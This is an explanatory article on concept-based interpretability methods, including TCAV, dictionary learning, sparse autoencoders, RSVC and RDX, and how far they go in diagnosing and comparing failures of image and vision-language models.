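# Concept-based explanations as tools for diagnosing model failures, and what they leave unexplained

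## What is a concept-based explanation, and what would it take to explain a failure?

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network has learned, or why it gave a particular output, in terms that people recognise, such as "striped", "water" or "hands lifting a barbell". A concept is a recognisable property tied to a pattern in the network's internal activity. People usually convey it with example inputs or a short label. Researchers developed most of the methods on image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, and later applied them to language models. Much of the interest is practical, because an engineer whose model keeps making a mistake can do more with a statement about water or stripes than with a list of millions of weights.

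Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou's *Meaningfully Explaining Model Mistakes Using Conceptual Counterfactuals* (2021) illustrates the idea with a photograph of a zebra that a classifier labels an African crocodile. In their conference slides, *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 78%.

The older way to explain such an error is a pixel heatmap, or saliency map. The usual method computes how fast the score for "African crocodile" changes as each pixel's value changes, and colours the pixel accordingly. Suppose the brightest region covers the zebra's legs and the surface around them. An engineer then knows where to look, but the model could be responding to the water, stripes reflected in it, a muddy colour, or the legs being hidden from view. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation*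 (2026) describes finding the influential pixels as a vital step that leaves open which visual concepts they represent. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) describes the gap as one between "where" and "what".

The concept explanation of the same error gives two scores, 0.43 for field and −0.79 for water. A positive score means that adding the concept would raise the probability of the right answer, and a negative score means that removing it would. So with more field and less water, the classifier would have been more likely to output "zebra". Abid and colleagues got these scores by searching for a few concept changes that would correct the answer. The search changes numbers inside the network, not the photograph, which greatly affects what the scores can show.

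### Activations and representations

A classifier passes a photograph through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. A layer's activations form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. In ResNet18, a standard image network that Abid and colleagues used for many of their experiments, the second-to-last layer produces 512 numbers per photograph.

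The points for thousands of photographs form an arrangement, with some close together and others far apart. This arrangement is the layer's representation. It determines which inputs the model treats as alike, because the later layers receive only the vector. The misclassified zebra photograph therefore has a vector in a region where the later layers compute a high crocodile score.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe interpretation as translation between the space of the model's numbers and a space whose axes are human concepts, which nobody has fully listed. Their method assumes that this translation can be linear, so that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and a vector further along that direction contains more of the concept. Most concept methods share this assumption but differ in how they obtain the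 directions.

### Concepts from labelled examples

A concept's direction can come from examples that people choose. To get a direction for "water", an analyst using the method of Kim and colleagues collects photographs that show water and a second set of random photographs. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's boundary is flat, and the vector perpendicular to it, pointing to the water side, is the concept activation vector (CAV). In some of Kim and colleagues' experiments, about 30 images from a search engine were enough to define a concept.

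A direction by itself shows only that the layer separates water pictures from other pictures. Whether the output depends on it is a further question, and the method that Kim and colleagues call Testing with CAVs (TCAV) addresses it with a derivative. Write f(x) for the layer's activations on photograph x, h for the function that the remaining layers compute from those activations to the crocodile score, and v for the water vector, scaled to length one. The sensitivity of the crocodile score to water is then

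S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

S(x) is the rate at which the crocodile score changes as the activations move slightly in the water direction. A heatmap uses the same kind of derivative, but with respect to single pixels. The TCAV score is the fraction of photographs in a class for which S(x) is above zero. If a tiny step towards water raises the crocodile score in 90 of 100 crocodile photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9.

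The score allows comparisons that a heatmap cannot support. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives the examples of whether "glass" or "paper" mattered to a prediction, and which mattered more. But the score counts only the direction of a concept's effect on each photograph, so a class in which water slightly raises every prediction gets the same 1.0 as a class in which water determines every prediction. The score also describes a class as a whole. A high water score for crocodiles would make the zebra error less surprising, but it would not show that water affected the prediction for that zebra.

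Any set of images, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5, the value under their null hypothesis. This filters out meaningless directions but doesn't guarantee that a direction means exactly what its label says, since the vector captures whatever the example pictures have in common. For example, when they ranked pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes.

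### Concepts discovered by dictionary learning

An analyst who supplies the concepts will find only those that occurred to someone beforehand. The alternative is to extract directions from the activations and name them afterwards. Fel and colleagues showed that several methods for doing so, which researchers had developed separately, all solve versions of one problem, dictionary learning. In the notation of Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, the problem is to find two matrices whose product comes close to the activations:

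A ≈ UW

The matrix A has one row for each of n images and one column for each of d neurons, so each row is one image's activation vector. W has k rows of length d, and each row is a direction that we interpret as a concept. U has n rows and k columns, and each entry is the amount of one concept in one image. Given A and k, the algorithm searches for the U and W that minimize the sum of squared differences between A and UW.

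An invented example with three images, three neurons and two concepts shows the arithmetic. The rows of W are (2, 1, 0), which we label "stripes", and (0, 1, 2), which we label "water".

| Photograph | Activations (row of A) | Stripes, water (row of U) | Reconstruction (row of UW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on grassland | 6, 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 6, 3, 0 |
| Crocodile in a river | 0, 4, 8 | 0, 4 | 0, 4, 8 |
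| Zebra in a river | 4.1, 4.8, 6.1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |

For the zebra in the river, two units of stripes give (4, 2, 0), three units of water give (0, 3, 6), and the sum is (4, 5, 6). The actual activations differ from this sum by 0.1 or 0.2 per neuron, a remainder that the factorisation drops. The middle neuron is active for all three photographs, so inspecting it alone would reveal little, but the two directions separate the photographs cleanly.

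The labels are the weak point. The algorithm returns (2, 1, 0), and a person looks at the images with the largest coefficients and picks a word. Here "zebra", "hooves" or "black and white" would fit as well as "stripes". More images narrow the choice but can't separate properties that always occur together. Kondapaneni and colleagues define a visual concept as the class of images that produce similar activation patterns, so the images define the concept and the reader chooses the word.

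Methods in this family place different constraints on U and W, which shape the concepts they produce. K-means clustering assigns each image exactly one concept, so the zebra in the river would have to count as either stripes or water. Principal component analysis requires the directions to be at right angles and permits negative amounts. It can also miss a concept that every image shares, because that concept adds no variation. Fel and colleagues give the example of a dog's head, which may seem unimportant to the class "dog" because every image contains one. Non-negative matrix factorisation requires every entry of U and W to be zero or more, so concepts can only add up, as in the table, and tend to correspond to parts of a scene.

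A sparse autoencoder (SAE) solves the same problem with a small neural network. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder multiplies these by the dictionary W to rebuild the vector. Fel and colleagues' formulation caps the number of nonzero coefficients per input. The dictionary can have more directions than the layer has neurons, which suits networks where one neuron takes part in several unrelated concepts, a phenomenon researchers call superposition. Once trained, the encoder computes the coefficients for a new input in a single pass. The method works on text as well as photographs, but it still doesn't name the directions it finds.

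Concept bottleneck models build the concepts into the classifier. *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) describes them as ordinary networks in which developers train the neurons of one layer to match a known vocabulary, using images labelled with concepts. The class decision then depends only on those neurons, in the simplest case through a weighted sum. Suppose a photo of a zebra in water scores 0.9 for stripes and 0.8 for water. If the crocodile class puts a weight of 3 on water and the zebra class puts a weight of 2 on stripes, crocodile wins by 2.4 to 1.8. An engineer can see that the concepts are right and the weights are wrong. If stripes had scored 0.1, the fault would have been in the concept layer. Bontempelli and colleagues stress this distinction because the two faults need different corrections. However,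 a developer has to build the model this way, while TCAV and dictionary learning work on a classifier that already exists. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) relates the approaches geometrically by treating the bottleneck's concept weights as another dictionary, with coefficients that cannot fall below zero.

### Hypothesis, tested cause, complete explanation

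Three claims need different evidence, though it is easy to move from one to the next without noticing: that the zebra's scores suggest water was involved, that the model failed because of water, and that we understand this failure.

The scores support the difference hypothesis that the zebra photographs this classifier gets wrong contain more water and less field than the ones it gets right. A difference hypothesis can also be about two models, for example that one represents stripes on a wet animal and the other does not. In both cases, nobody has yet tested the difference as a cause. Perhaps photographers shoot zebras in rivers from further away, at dusk, or with the legs out of sight. Any of these could cause the errors even if the water does not.

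Showing that water causes the errors requires an experiment. One could take many photographs of zebras in rivers, replace the water with grass while keeping the animal, pose and light the same, and count the errors before and after. In a second set of copies, one could replace the water with different water to check whether the editing itself affects the classifier. If errors fell from 40 in 100 to 10 in 100 with grass and stayed at 40 with the substitute water, water would be a tested cause of failure for this classifier and this kind of photograph. The ten remaining errors would need another explanation.

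Abid and colleagues intervene on the activations for the zebra image, which gives real evidence about the layers that take those activations as input, but weaker evidence about water in photographs. Their method searches for changes that correct the model's answer, so a corrected answer is expected. The direction labelled "water" may also stand for something else. Abid and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes gives "water" or "ashcan" as the reason for a mistake on a picture of skin, and they suspect that those directions resemble textures relevant to the skin task.

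A complete explanation of the failure would contain four things:

1. Which inputs fail. The error might affect all zebras in water, only those in muddy water, or every grassland animal that the classifier meets in a river. One photograph cannot settle this.
2. What change would prevent the failure. The grass-for-water experiment would supply this part, if the errors fell.
3. How the model computes the wrong output. This means following the calculation from pixels to the crocodile score, including why the evidence from the stripes failed to outweigh the rest. Even a concept bottleneck model leaves a gap here, since the steps from pixels to its "stripes" neuron are as opaque as in any other network.
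4. Why training produced this computation.

The zebra's scores help least with the last of these, the origin of the failure. The slides list some possible origins: too few images of this kind in the training data, faulty preprocessing, or a spurious correlation, meaning a feature that accompanies the right answer in training without making it right. Water could be such a feature if most crocodiles in the training set are shown in rivers. It could equally be that the training set has hardly any images of zebras in water. The two scores are consistent with both explanations. The slides suggest training on zebras from more varied environments or processing the background carefully, but which would help depends on the origin, and the scores don't identify it.

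The four-part standard is a working definition, stricter than the field's usual terms. Bontempelli and colleagues call a set of concepts sufficient for one decision if it fully determines the correct label, and a complete vocabulary if it does so for every input. Other work uses a "completeness score", which measures how much of a model's predictive accuracy can be recovered from concept scores alone. A set of concepts could pass both tests without meeting the third and fourth parts of the standard. Kim and colleagues also require less of an interpretation. They say it need not be perfect, may fail to explain some aspects of the model, and will unavoidably miss some human concepts.

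## What does comparing the concepts of two models reveal?

If one classifier labels zebras in rivers correctly and another labels them crocodiles, an obvious possible cause is a concept that only the first classifier has. Finding that concept requires comparing the two models' representations, but most established tools for doing this return only a number.

### A single similarity score

A widely used number is centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its linear version, the analyst runs the same n images through both models and subtracts each neuron's average activation. For each model, the analyst then fills in an n-by-n table in which the entry for images i and j is the dot product of their activation vectors, which is large if the model represents the two images alike. Writing K and L for the two tables,

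CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of images. The score is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when they have no overlap. The two models can have different numbers of neurons, since the score compares only how they arrange the images.

CKA combines all pairs of images into one sum, so it doesn't show where two models differ. A score of 0.9 could come from two models that arrange every image slightly differently, or from two that agree on everything except zebras in rivers, which one model places among the zebras and the other among the crocodiles. An engineer would want to know which. Kondapaneni and colleagues raise this objection to similarity scores in general. They add that two models can reach the same accuracy with quite different representations, so comparing outputs doesn't reveal these differences either.

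### RSVC: predicting one model's concepts from the other

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* introduces RSVC, a method that compares two models one concept and one class at a time. For the class "crocodile", RSVC starts with the images that the first model labels as crocodiles, rightly or wrongly, including the misclassified zebra. It cuts each image into 16 patches, because a patch is more likely than a whole image to show a single thing. It then uses dictionary learning to factorise the patches' activations into ten concepts. RSVC finds ten concepts for the second model in the same way. Finally, it pools both models' patches and recomputes how much of each concept every patch contains.

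One could look for pairs of concepts, one from each model, whose coefficients rise and fall together. Kondapaneni and colleagues use this as a quick way to compare many layers, but it can underestimate what the models share. If the factorisation puts a dog's ears and snout into one concept for the first model and two separate concepts for the second, no pair will match well, even though both models represent both features.

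The main method avoids the problem by using the second model's full activations. For each concept of the first model, a linear regression searches for weights w that minimise

(1/n) Σ (A₂w − u₁)² + λ‖w‖₁

Here u₁ lists the amounts of the concept in the n patches according to the first model, and A₂ holds the second model's activations for the same patches. The last term, with λ set to 0.1, penalises large weights and drives most of them to zero, so that the prediction depends on few neurons. RSVC then correlates the predicted amounts with the real ones on held-out images. A correlation near 1 means that the second model's layer contains the information that makes up the concept, while one near 0 means that the regression could not recover it. RSVC then swaps the models' roles. For comparison, each model also predicts its own concepts, and it predicts them much better than the other model's.

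A concept found in only one of the two models can have little effect on that model's predictions. RSVC therefore estimates how important each concept is. It raises the concept amounts from zero to their actual values in 30 steps, averages the rate at which the class score changes along the way, and multiplies that average by the concept's actual amount.

In the replacement test, the analyst takes the first model's table of coefficients, replaces one concept's column with the values predicted from the second model, rebuilds the activations, and runs the first model's final layer on them. The three invented photographs in the table above had water amounts of 0, 4 and 3. Suppose the regression from a second model predicts 0, 4 and 1. The third photograph, the zebra in the river, now has two units of stripes and one of water, so its rebuilt activations change from (4, 5, 6) to (4, 3, 2). If the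 final layer's output changes from "crocodile" to "zebra", the mismatch matters. The two lists of water amounts disagree only on this photograph, the one we care about, so their correlation is still 0.85, which would look reassuring.

Kondapaneni and colleagues measure the effect of a replacement by the distance between the rebuilt activations, the divergence between the output scores, and the share of predictions that stay the same. To remove the part of the effect caused by imperfect regression, they compare against a baseline in which the replacement values are predicted from the first model's own activations.

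The test is an intervention, so it is better evidence than a correlation, but it intervenes only on the first model. It estimates what that model would output if one of its concepts were only as good as the version recoverable from the second model. It doesn't add the missing concept to the second model and check whether errors disappear. A changed prediction also isn't necessarily a worse one, because the test compares two predictions with each other and not with the true label.

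### Concept differences that RSVC found

Kondapaneni and colleagues first tested RSVC on two models whose difference they already knew. They trained two ResNet18 networks from scratch on NABirds, a set of bird photographs labeled by species, and pasted a 20-by-20-pixel pink square at random positions on some of the photographs. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of the common eider, a sea duck, so it helped identify that class. For the other, it appeared on 50% of the photographs of every class, so it didn't help identify any of them. In the test images, every eider had a square.

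RSVC found a concept in the first network whose strongest patches all showed the square. Predicting this concept from the second network's activations gave a similarity of about zero. Two other eider concepts, for the black-and-white plumage and the water behind the bird, had high similarity across the networks, so RSVC identified only the planted concept as a difference among the three.

Both networks classified about 34% of the test photographs correctly, so the clear difference in concepts did not appear in overall accuracy. This isn't very surprising, because the eider is one class among hundreds, and accuracy on it could change a lot with little effect on the average. The square would cause errors on particular photographs, such as eiders without it or other birds with it, and an analyst would have to create such photographs to count the errors. RSVC found a true hypothesis about how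 the models differ, but whether that difference leads to failures remained untested.

A less tidy experiment shows the opposite pattern. Kondapaneni and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on NABirds without 169 classes of waterbirds, then refitted only its final layer on all the classes. Its accuracy was 25%, against 34% for a network trained on everything. Yet RSVC found only slightly more dissimilar concepts between these two networks than between two that differed only in their random seed. The researchers describe this result as surprising.

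Natural images give the method more concepts to compare. The main comparison used four pairs of networks, three of them trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With ten concepts per class, each ImageNet model had 10,000 concepts. Most had a cross-model similarity above 0.6. A few were both important to one model and poorly predicted from the other, but Kondapaneni and colleagues attribute most of the difference between models to concepts of medium similarity and medium importance, which together change the outputs considerably. This complicates diagnosis, because many slightly different concepts are harder to turn into a clear hypothesis than one missing concept.

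The best-known of the few unique concepts is one in ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet18, that is strongest for pictures of hands or arms lifting a barbell. Kondapaneni and colleagues tried to predict it from the activations of a different type of network, the small vision transformer ViT-S. The predictions were too high for image patches showing weight plates and gym equipment, and too low for those showing hands, people and squat racks. The researchers conclude that ViT-S appears to have no feature for hands lifting weights.

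I would put less weight on "no feature" than on the pattern of mistakes.

The regression is linear and uses only one layer, so ViT-S could still represent the lifting hands in a way that a weighted sum of that layer's neurons doesn't capture. Factorisation also loses more information in some networks than in others, and Kondapaneni and colleagues warn that this may explain some of the similarity scores. The comparison covers how the two networks represent barbell pictures and doesn't measure how many each gets wrong. ViT-S is slightly more accurate on ImageNet as a whole, at 81.3% against 79.8% for the other network.

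In the other direction, ViT-S has a concept for mixed fruit, including strawberries, that ResNet50's activations could not reproduce at all. Neither absence has to be a defect. Kondapaneni and colleagues say that a dissimilar concept need not go with worse performance on its class, because there are many correct ways to recognise an object.

The replacement tests broadly showed the expected trends. The worse the second model predicted a concept, the more the rebuilt activations changed. Replacing a concept changed the output scores only if the concept was important enough, however poor the prediction was. Whether the predicted class changed depended on both similarity and importance. These trends held roughly for all four pairs, which supports using similarity and importance together to decide which differences to examine more closely.

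When Kondapaneni and colleagues raised the number of concepts per class, the number of dissimilar concepts grew disproportionately. Random variation in training also produces differences. They fine-tuned DINO, a vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled images, twice on NABirds with different random seeds, and the average similarity between the two copies was 0.89. Between DINO and a network with a different kind of pretraining, it was 0.80. A good part of the shortfall from a perfect score therefore appears even between two training runs of the same model.

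### RDX: starting from the disagreements

RSVC extracts each model's concepts separately and then looks for differences. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) argue in *Representational Difference Explanations* that this order can hide the difference. To show this, they trained a small network on images of handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s and saved it during the first pass through the data, at 94% accuracy, and again at the end of the fifth, at 98%. They then factorised each version's activations into three concepts and displayed the images with the largest coefficients, as is usual. The displays for the two versions were practically the same.

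The reason is that the displays leave out the images on which the two versions differed. Both versions had a concept that was strongest for 5s and weaker for 3s and 8s. In the more accurate version, the coefficients for the 3s and 8s were lower, so it separated them better from the 5s. The difference of interest was entirely in these middling coefficients. The top images were clear, typical 5s in both versions.

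Two other methods did no better. The k-means clusters looked alike for both versions because typical digits lie near the centre of a cluster. Sparse autoencoders were misleading, because the display for the less accurate version looked tidier. However, these autoencoders had only three directions, one for each display, and sparse autoencoders usually have far more. The result is therefore stronger evidence against showing only the strongest examples than against sparse autoencoders in general.

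The alternative, RDX, compares the two arrangements of images directly, without a dictionary. For each image, it ranks all the others from nearest to furthest, separately in model A and model B. Ranks make the models comparable even if the distances in one are ten times those in the other.

Subtracting the ranks would treat all changes alike, but a change from rank 1 to rank 101 means that B separates an image from its closest neighbour in A, while a change from 500 to 600 means very little. RDX therefore uses a "locally biased" difference. For images i and j with ranks a in model A and b in model B,

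G = tanh(γ · (a − b) / min(a, b))

Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to changes among near neighbours, and the tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. The constant γ, usually 0.05 or 0.1, controls how fast the result approaches those limits. G is negative when the images are closer in A. RDX then converts G into an affinity, exp(−5G), which is large for pairs that are close only in A. The following example pairs use γ = 0.1.

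| Rank in A | Rank in B | G | Affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | −1.00 | 148 |
| 500 | 600 | −0.02 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.007 |

Next, RDX averages the two affinities for each pair of images, one for each order, and uses the averages as the strengths of the links in a network of images. Spectral clustering then divides the images into groups so that the links between groups have a low total strength and the groups are not too unequal in size. RDX makes one more group than it needs and discards the one with the lowest average affinity, which holds images that the models arrange similarly. From each remaining group, it picks the image with the strongest links to its neighbours and shows it with those neighbours in a three-by-three grid.

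Each concept consists only of its grid of images, with no hidden direction or list of coefficients, so a reader sees everything the explanation contains. However, a graded property such as roundness has to be split across several grids. Swapping A and B in the procedure gives the groups of images that only B represents as similar. The method needs no training, but its table of distances grows with the square of the number of images. Kondapaneni and colleagues used it on up to about 5,000 images.

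### What the grids showed

For the two versions of the digit network, RDX found oddly written 3s, 5s and 8s that the less accurate version placed together and the more accurate one kept apart. It also found difficult 3s and 5s that only the more accurate version grouped by digit, but it produced no such grid for 8s. Kondapaneni and colleagues checked this by training a simple classifier on each representation, and the two classifiers agreed on 98% of the 8s but only 95% of the 3s and 5s. These grids plausibly explain the four-point gap in accuracy, but confirming this would require counting how many of the less accurate version's extra errors fall among digits of the kinds shown.

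The spotted-wing test used a concept bottleneck model for bird species, which represents each photograph as a list of 112 scores for named properties. Kondapaneni and colleagues deleted the score for "spotted wing" and compared the shortened lists with the full ones. Nearly all the birds in the grids for the full version had spotted wings, while the grids for the shortened version mixed birds with and without spots. A form of matrix factorisation produced grids of yellow birds, seabirds and black birds for both versions, which did not distinguish the two versions and had no connection to spots.

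Here the cause of the difference in representation is certain, because the experimenters created it. RDX passed similar tests with digit networks that they had trained to merge 4s with 9s or to treat upside-down digits as separate classes. These tests are good evidence that RDX finds real differences between representations, but they provide little evidence about errors, since deleting one score out of 112 may not change which species the model outputs.

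Nobody knows in advance what a comparison of ready-made models should find. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared DINO with its successor DINOv2 on photographs of gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys. They first applied a linear transformation to bring one model's representation as close as possible to the other's, as measured by CKA, and then examined the differences that remained.

The grids specific to DINOv2 mostly corresponded to types of animal: tan gibbons, gibbons with white fur on the face, spider monkeys, and siamangs in varied surroundings. Those specific to DINO reflected where or how the photograph was taken, such as siamangs on grass, animals behind fencing, distant animals among branches, and blurred pictures taken through glass. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 is less affected by the background and would be better at telling similar species apart.

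DINO groups primates by fences and grass, but that doesn't necessarily mean it confuses one primate with another. Simple classifiers trained on the two representations reached 91.8% accuracy for DINO and 92.1% for DINOv2, so DINO's representation evidently contains enough other information to identify the animal nearly as often. The two classifiers may still fail on different photographs, which overall accuracy would not show. In a further experiment on maple trees, only some of the grids corresponded to differences in classification.

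### What the binary success rate leaves out

Kondapaneni and colleagues compare RDX with other methods using the binary success rate, the share of image pairs within model A's grids that are closer, by rank, in A than in B. RDX scored higher than all the dictionary methods, whether or not the experimenters had deliberately introduced the difference between the models.

Some of that advantage is built in, because RDX selects images for being closer in A than in B, which is what the score measures, while the other methods select for something else. Kondapaneni and colleagues also chose γ by trying several values on one comparison in each group of experiments and keeping the one with the best success rate. Still, the score shows that the other methods often display images on which the models don't disagree, which is a fault in a tool for comparison.

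The score does not measure whether a person would understand the grid. In one digit comparison, two variants of RDX both scored well, but one showed three clean grids of 3s, which was the planted difference, while the other showed one such grid and two unrelated grids. For this reason, Kondapaneni and colleagues advise against optimising the score directly and recommend always inspecting the images as well. The score also does not reflect how much of the total disagreement the grids cover. Five grids hold at most 45 images, out of 1,500 in the primate comparison. The calculation also leaves out labels and predictions, so a method could score perfectly on differences that never change a model's answer.

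### A shared dictionary, and a comparison by training data

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trains one set of concepts for several models at once. At each training step, the encoder for one randomly chosen model turns that model's activations into concept coefficients, and each model's decoder tries to reconstruct its own model's activations from them. This favours concepts that the models share, and the paper found that more widely shared concepts tended to be more important. It also reports features specific to DINOv2, though finding differences is a by-product of the method. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) compares learning algorithms, such as training with and without pretraining, by how the resulting models use their training data. It looks for a change to the input that alters the predictions of models trained one way but not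 those of models trained the other way. Its definition of a difference therefore includes a counterfactual test, and the link to training data offers evidence about where a difference came from, which neither RSVC nor RDX addresses.

### How far the claims go

The developers of these methods claim less than a reader might infer from the barbell or primate pictures. For RSVC, Kondapaneni and colleagues claim that some of the differences between two models come from concepts that one model has and the other represents poorly. On failures, they say only that comparison "may be helpful in identifying sources of model failures" in the future. In one comparison, adding car photographs to the training data had produced concepts for particular car models. They wrote that this result matched intuition but was "not a complete explanation of model behavior".

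Kondapaneni and colleagues claim that RDX isolates differences between representations, and they list linking those differences to task performance as future work. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning and Comparing Vision Representations to Improve Understanding and Performance*, Kondapaneni (2025) recalls wanting a method that could explain precisely why two models disagree on a particular prediction. He also criticises explanation methods for having unclear goals, oversimplifying, and producing thousands of explanations, more than anyone could read.

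## How much of a difference in errors does a concept difference account for?

Suppose model A lacks a concept that model B has, and on a test of 1,000 images A gets 200 wrong and B gets 120 wrong. The concept appears in 300 of the images, and of those A gets 90 wrong and B gets 30 wrong. So 60 of A's 80 extra errors, or 75%, are on images that contain the concept, though these are only 30% of the test.

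This explanation could be wrong. The concept may not matter for the task, or it may only be correlated with whatever causes the errors. A may also have the concept, in the sense that an analyst can read it from A's activations, and still give the wrong answer.

### Concepts that don't affect the answers

Kondapaneni and colleagues found some differences of this kind when they compared two models on photographs of Norway, silver, sugar and red maples. One was CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. The other, CLIP-iNat, was a copy of CLIP trained further on photographs from iNaturalist, a platform for wildlife observations. A linear classifier told the four species apart with 75.2% accuracy using CLIP's representation and 79.6% using CLIP-iNat's, a gap of 4.4 percentage points.

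RDX looks for images that only one of two models places close together. It produced five grids of nine images specific to CLIP-iNat, and Kondapaneni and colleagues describe how the two classifiers performed on four of the grids.

| What the grid shows | CLIP-iNat | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar maples in varied seasons, backgrounds and light | 7 of 9 right | 5 of 9 right |
| Young, bushy trees near rocks and water, mostly silver maples | 8 of 9 right | 4 of 9 right |
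| Red maples in autumn colours | Reasonably good | Reasonably good |
| Silver maples, some in autumn colours and some green | Reasonably good | Reasonably good |

In the autumn grids, CLIP-iNat keeps red and silver maples in separate groups even when both have autumn leaves. CLIP groups them less tightly, perhaps because it arranges maples by colour or season, but it still mostly tells the two species apart in these images. The researchers conclude that this difference in grouping may not be important for classification.

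The sugar maples and the young trees near water do match a difference in classification, but very few images are involved. For the young trees, the classifiers must have disagreed on at least four images. If those were the only disagreements and each was equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the same model one time in eight. RDX also picks the images on which the representations differ most, so the grids can't show how much of the 4.4-point gap comes from photographs like these.

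The researchers suggest that CLIP-iNat associates young trees near water with silver maples, and that this association works well on the dataset. If so, part of its advantage could come from a spurious cue, and it might do worse on a silver maple in a car park.

In a similar comparison on crows and ravens, accuracy was 79.0% for CLIP and 78.7% for CLIP-iNat. RDX still found concepts specific to each, including bird footprints for CLIP and large ravens on hillsides or beaches for CLIP-iNat. Kondapaneni and colleagues leave the link between concept differences and performance for future work, and propose including information from the classifier in later versions of RDX.

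### Concepts that stand in for something else

A concept can also accompany a gap in performance without causing it. Image networks tend to rely on texture, such as fur, more than on shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted training photographs in the styles of different paintings, which preserves the shapes but scrambles the textures. Networks trained on these images relied more on shape and were more accurate on noisy and blurred images. Many researchers took this to mean that relying on shape makes a network robust.

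To test that reading, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, increased the reliance on shape in another way. They trained networks on 20 ImageNet classes, adding either repainted photographs or edge maps, which are outline drawings without texture. Of 400 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the ordinary network classified 63 by shape, the one trained on repainted photographs 144, and the one trained on edge maps 155.

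The edge-map network was less robust than the network trained on repainted photographs, and edge maps brought no consistent improvement on corrupted images. If shape were responsible for the robustness, the edge-map network should have been at least as robust. Painting styles onto the edge maps produced the strongest reliance on shape. Blending the original photographs, textures included, back into those images greatly reduced that reliance but produced the greatest robustness. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles made the networks robust and that the shape bias was a by-product. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) likewise reports that networks with more shape bias usually handle changes of style better but noise worse.

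An analyst comparing an ordinary network with one trained on repainted photographs would therefore have found real differences in both concepts and errors, but would have been wrong about what caused the difference in errors.

Mummadi and colleagues also retrained only the few parameters that rescale and shift a network's activations, and this considerably increased the network's reliance on shape. They infer that ordinary networks already learn shape features but give them little weight.

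### Concepts that are present but unused

Researchers usually look for such a concept with a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts a property from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the layer contains the information, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a layer can carry information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the directions a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance changed.

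Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, compared what probes could read from models with the models' answers. They tested five small models that answer questions about images in words, one of them in two training versions. They used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differed in only one respect, such as which of a truck's blinkers was on or which way a pedestrian was walking.

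For the comparison, they trained probes on the final vector from which the model computes its answer. Only a linear step separates this vector from the scores for possible next words, so the researchers argue that information not encoded linearly can no longer affect the answer. The results below are for objects five metres away.

| Question | Model | Right answers | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
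| Which blinker is on? | Qwen3-VL | 100% | 99.9% |
| Which blinker is on? | InternVL3.5 | 50% | 99.9% |
| How many traffic barrels are there? | InternVL3.5 | 74.2% | 96.1% |
| Which way is the bicycle moving? | All six versions | 38–50% | 75–87% |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | All six versions | 45–53% | 60.5–66.7% |

Guessing would score 20% on the barrel question, where the count ranges from zero to four, and 50% on the others. The probe reads the correct blinker side from InternVL3.5's final vector almost every time, so the model encodes the difference between left and right even though its answers, unlike Qwen3-VL's, don't reflect it. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure, meaning that the information is linearly readable but the answer is wrong. In a perceptual failure, the information is not linearly readable at the last layer, as was largely the case for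 the pedestrian's direction. The bicycle results fall between the two.

A failure can count as perceptual even when the part of the model that processes the image retained the information needed. In Ovis2.5, another of the models, this part kept enough of the spatial layout to work out an object's direction at short range, but the language part failed to carry this into the final vector. For distant objects, the researchers place the main bottleneck in the image-processing part. The distinction between perceptual and cognitive failures matters because they suggest different repairs: a better image encoder for perceptual failures, and training that better connects images with words for cognitive ones.

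Adding the blinker direction found by a probe to InternVL3.5's activations switched the blinker in the model's description in 26 of 31 usable cases. So the direction can affect the output, even though the model does no better than chance when asked directly about the blinker. The test was generous because it counted a case as a success if any of five strengths worked, and it included no comparison with random directions. For DriveFusionQA, a model trained further on driving, the same procedure changed the stated number of pedestrians in only 3 of 38 cases, although the probe read that number with 82.2% accuracy.

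The vocabulary may be part of the cause. A model chooses its next word from about 150,000 fragments of text, and variants such as "tw" can take probability away from "Two". In several cases, a simple classifier given these variants' scores nearly closed the gap between answers and probe. For InternVL3.5's blinkers, the most extreme case in the table, the classifier narrowed the gap only slightly and relied on fragments unrelated to left or right, so this case remains unexplained.

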